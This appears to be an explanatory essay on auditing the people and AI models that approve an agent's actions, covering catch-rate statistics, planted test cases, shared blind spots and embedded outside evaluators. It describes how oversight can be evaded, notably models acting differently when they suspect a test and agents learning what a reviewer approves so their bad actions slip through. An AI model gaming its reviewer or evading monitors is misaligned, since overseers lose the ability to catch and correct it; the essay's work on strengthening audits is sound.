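Review time is good evidence only when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the request. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word request, so someone who approves it after one second has not read it. A reviewer who takes a minute may have read it closely or been doing something else. A quick review can also be adequate, since a developer can recognise a command that lists the files in a folder at a glance.

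Managers may also use time records to hurry people. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding in advance whether to cover an expensive treatment, and four and a half for a hospital discharge. Doctors there told a colleague that four minutes per case wasn't enough "if you want to do a good job." If there were a minimum time instead, reviewers would leave the window open and do something else.

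A more useful record shows whether the reviewer looked at what mattered. A program can log whether someone opened the file that a command would run, or expanded a command too long for the screen. An auditor can also compare how long each reviewer spends on risky and harmless requests. Most developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look more closely at risky requests. If they do, their logs should show longer pauses before those requests. A reviewer who spends 0.8 seconds on a request, whether it is risky or harmless, is probably not reading it.

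### An audit of 10,000 actions

Suppose an overseer approves 9,900 of an agent's 10,000 actions and rejects 100. An auditor draws 300 of the approvals at random, has them checked blind and finds no errors.

If a share p of the approvals were bad, the chance of drawing 300 without hitting one would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which is that after n checks with no error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here 3/300 is 1%. (Lijo's 352 drafts for an error rate below 0.85% come from the same calculation.)

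A 1% error rate among the 9,900 approvals would mean the overseer let 99 bad actions through. Even if all 100 rejections were right, the catch rate would be only about 50%. After a check that finds no errors, the most likely number of bad approvals is still zero. But an overseer who caught only two-thirds of the bad actions would have let 50 through, and would still pass this check about 22% of the time.

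The auditor then plants 100 bad actions, and the overseer catches 90. The usual formula gives a margin of about six percentage points either way, so the catch rate is roughly 84% to 96%. (An exact calculation gives 82% to 95%.)

| What the auditor knows | Bad actions approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 approvals, 100 rejections | unknown | unknown |
| 300 approvals re-checked, no error; all rejections right | 0 to 99 | 50% to 100% |
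| The same, but 40 of the 100 rejections were wrong | 0 to 99 | 38% to 100% |
| No error found and all rejections right, but the second reviewer spots only 70% of bad actions | 0 to 141 | 41% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 planted cases caught; all rejections right | 4 to 19 | 84% to 96% |

The last row assumes that the planted actions are as hard to catch as the real ones, which the auditor can't prove. If the planted actions are easier to catch, the random re-check offers some protection. Suppose the overseer caught 90% of the planted actions but only 60% of the real bad ones. About 67 real bad actions would have got through, and 300 re-checks would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would suggest about 33 bad approvals in all, and a careful auditor would then doubt that the planted actions were as hard to catch as the real ones.

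Re-checking all 100 rejections should come first, since it takes only about eight hours at five minutes a case and shows how many good actions the overseer blocked. Re-checking the 300 approvals as well brings the total to about 33 hours. To show by re-checks alone that the overseer caught at least 90% of bad actions, the auditor would have to check about 2,200 approvals and find no mistakes, which would take over 180 hours. (The rule of three gives a figure a few hundred higher because it ignores how large a share of all approvals the sample would be.)

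Sorting the approvals by risk first saves much of this work. Suppose 8,900 of them could not have done any harm, for instance because they only listed files, and 1,000 could have. If the auditor draws all 300 re-checks from the risky group and finds no error, then by the rule of three there could be up to about ten bad approvals instead of 99, and the catch rate is at least 91% if the rejections were right. The auditor should still sample some of the supposedly harmless group, because the sorting can be wrong. For example, an agent that reads a file full of passwords changes nothing on the computer but may put the passwords somewhere they can leak.

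### When the reviewer is a model

An AI reviewer is much easier to test than a human one. An auditor can show it 10,000 planted actions overnight, and if it catches 9,000, its catch rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The auditor can also show it the same action twenty times to see whether its answer changes, or have this month's version review the actions that last month's version approved.

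An audit of an AI reviewer goes out of date quickly because a company can replace the model overnight, whereas a human reviewer changes little in a few months. An audit of Claude Code's classifier would no longer have applied once Yang and colleagues put a stronger model into it, because the new version made very different mistakes. The company should test each new version for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections before using it.

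A bigger problem is that the reviewer may share blind spots with the agent it checks. If both come from the same company or learned from similar text, they may misread an instruction in the same way. An agent might wrongly conclude that "clean up the old files" covers a colleague's folder, and the reviewer might agree for the same reason. A test bank written by a similar model would probably leave out the same cases.

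Shared blind spots can also undermine a way of estimating the catch rate without knowing how many actions were bad. If two reviewers judge the same 10,000 actions and make independent mistakes, the share of the second reviewer's correct rejections that the first also rejected estimates the first one's catch rate. Ecologists count fish the same way, marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next net. Two models can easily judge all 10,000 actions, which would take people weeks.

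But suppose that 100 of the actions are bad, and that neither model recognises 50 of them as dangerous. Each model catches 45 of the other 50, and about 40 of those are caught by both. The calculation then gives each model a catch rate of about 90%, when the true rate is 45%. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A human second reviewer would differ more from the first model, but Anthropic's testers also missed most of what got past its classifier, so people and models may overlook some of the same things.

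Auditors can reduce the problem by collecting test cases from outside the model's family. They can ask security specialists to write them, or turn every real accident the reviewer missed into a new case. They also need to keep some cases from the developers, because a model trained on the test cases will pass the test without necessarily becoming a better reviewer.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, says that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this effect. It also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for during reinforcement learning, a kind of training. An agent rewarded in training for getting past a reviewer may learn what that reviewer approves, much as Facebook's moderators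 learned to predict their checkers. The catch rate on planted cases would then stay high while the agent's own bad actions slipped through, because the auditor's planted cases would not reflect what the agent had learned.

### Who audits the companies, and what they may publish

In the autumn of 2026, two large AI developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the kind of access an employee has. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, because when Gujarat's factories chose and paid their own auditors,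 the auditors gave false passes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to study the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

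Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

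Conversations with staff help an evaluator audit reviewers, because staff know which prompts everyone clicks through and which alerts nobody reads. The evaluator can then plant test cases there. Von Arx made the general point that employees "help you find your blind spots".

The announced projects mostly examine the models and the companies' tests of them, and only partly the reviewers. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. One of their questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about doing so, which concerns the overseer's catch rate. An outside test by METR in 2026 also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

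Evaluators can't always publish what they learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce is allowed to state whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of its report. Apollo Research has also secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

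METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms work in practice. METR could share its main conclusions about how far AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to hand over the missing material and accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

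In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is easier to measure how often the people and models who approve an agent's actions catch dangerous ones, at least for dangers that an auditor can imitate. The results are also easier to publish. A list of the planted commands that got through would help attackers, so a company has good reason to keep it private. It has much less reason to withhold the number of cases planted, the number caught, the number of harmless actions blocked and the method of choosing the cases. A reader could use this information to work out the margins of error.
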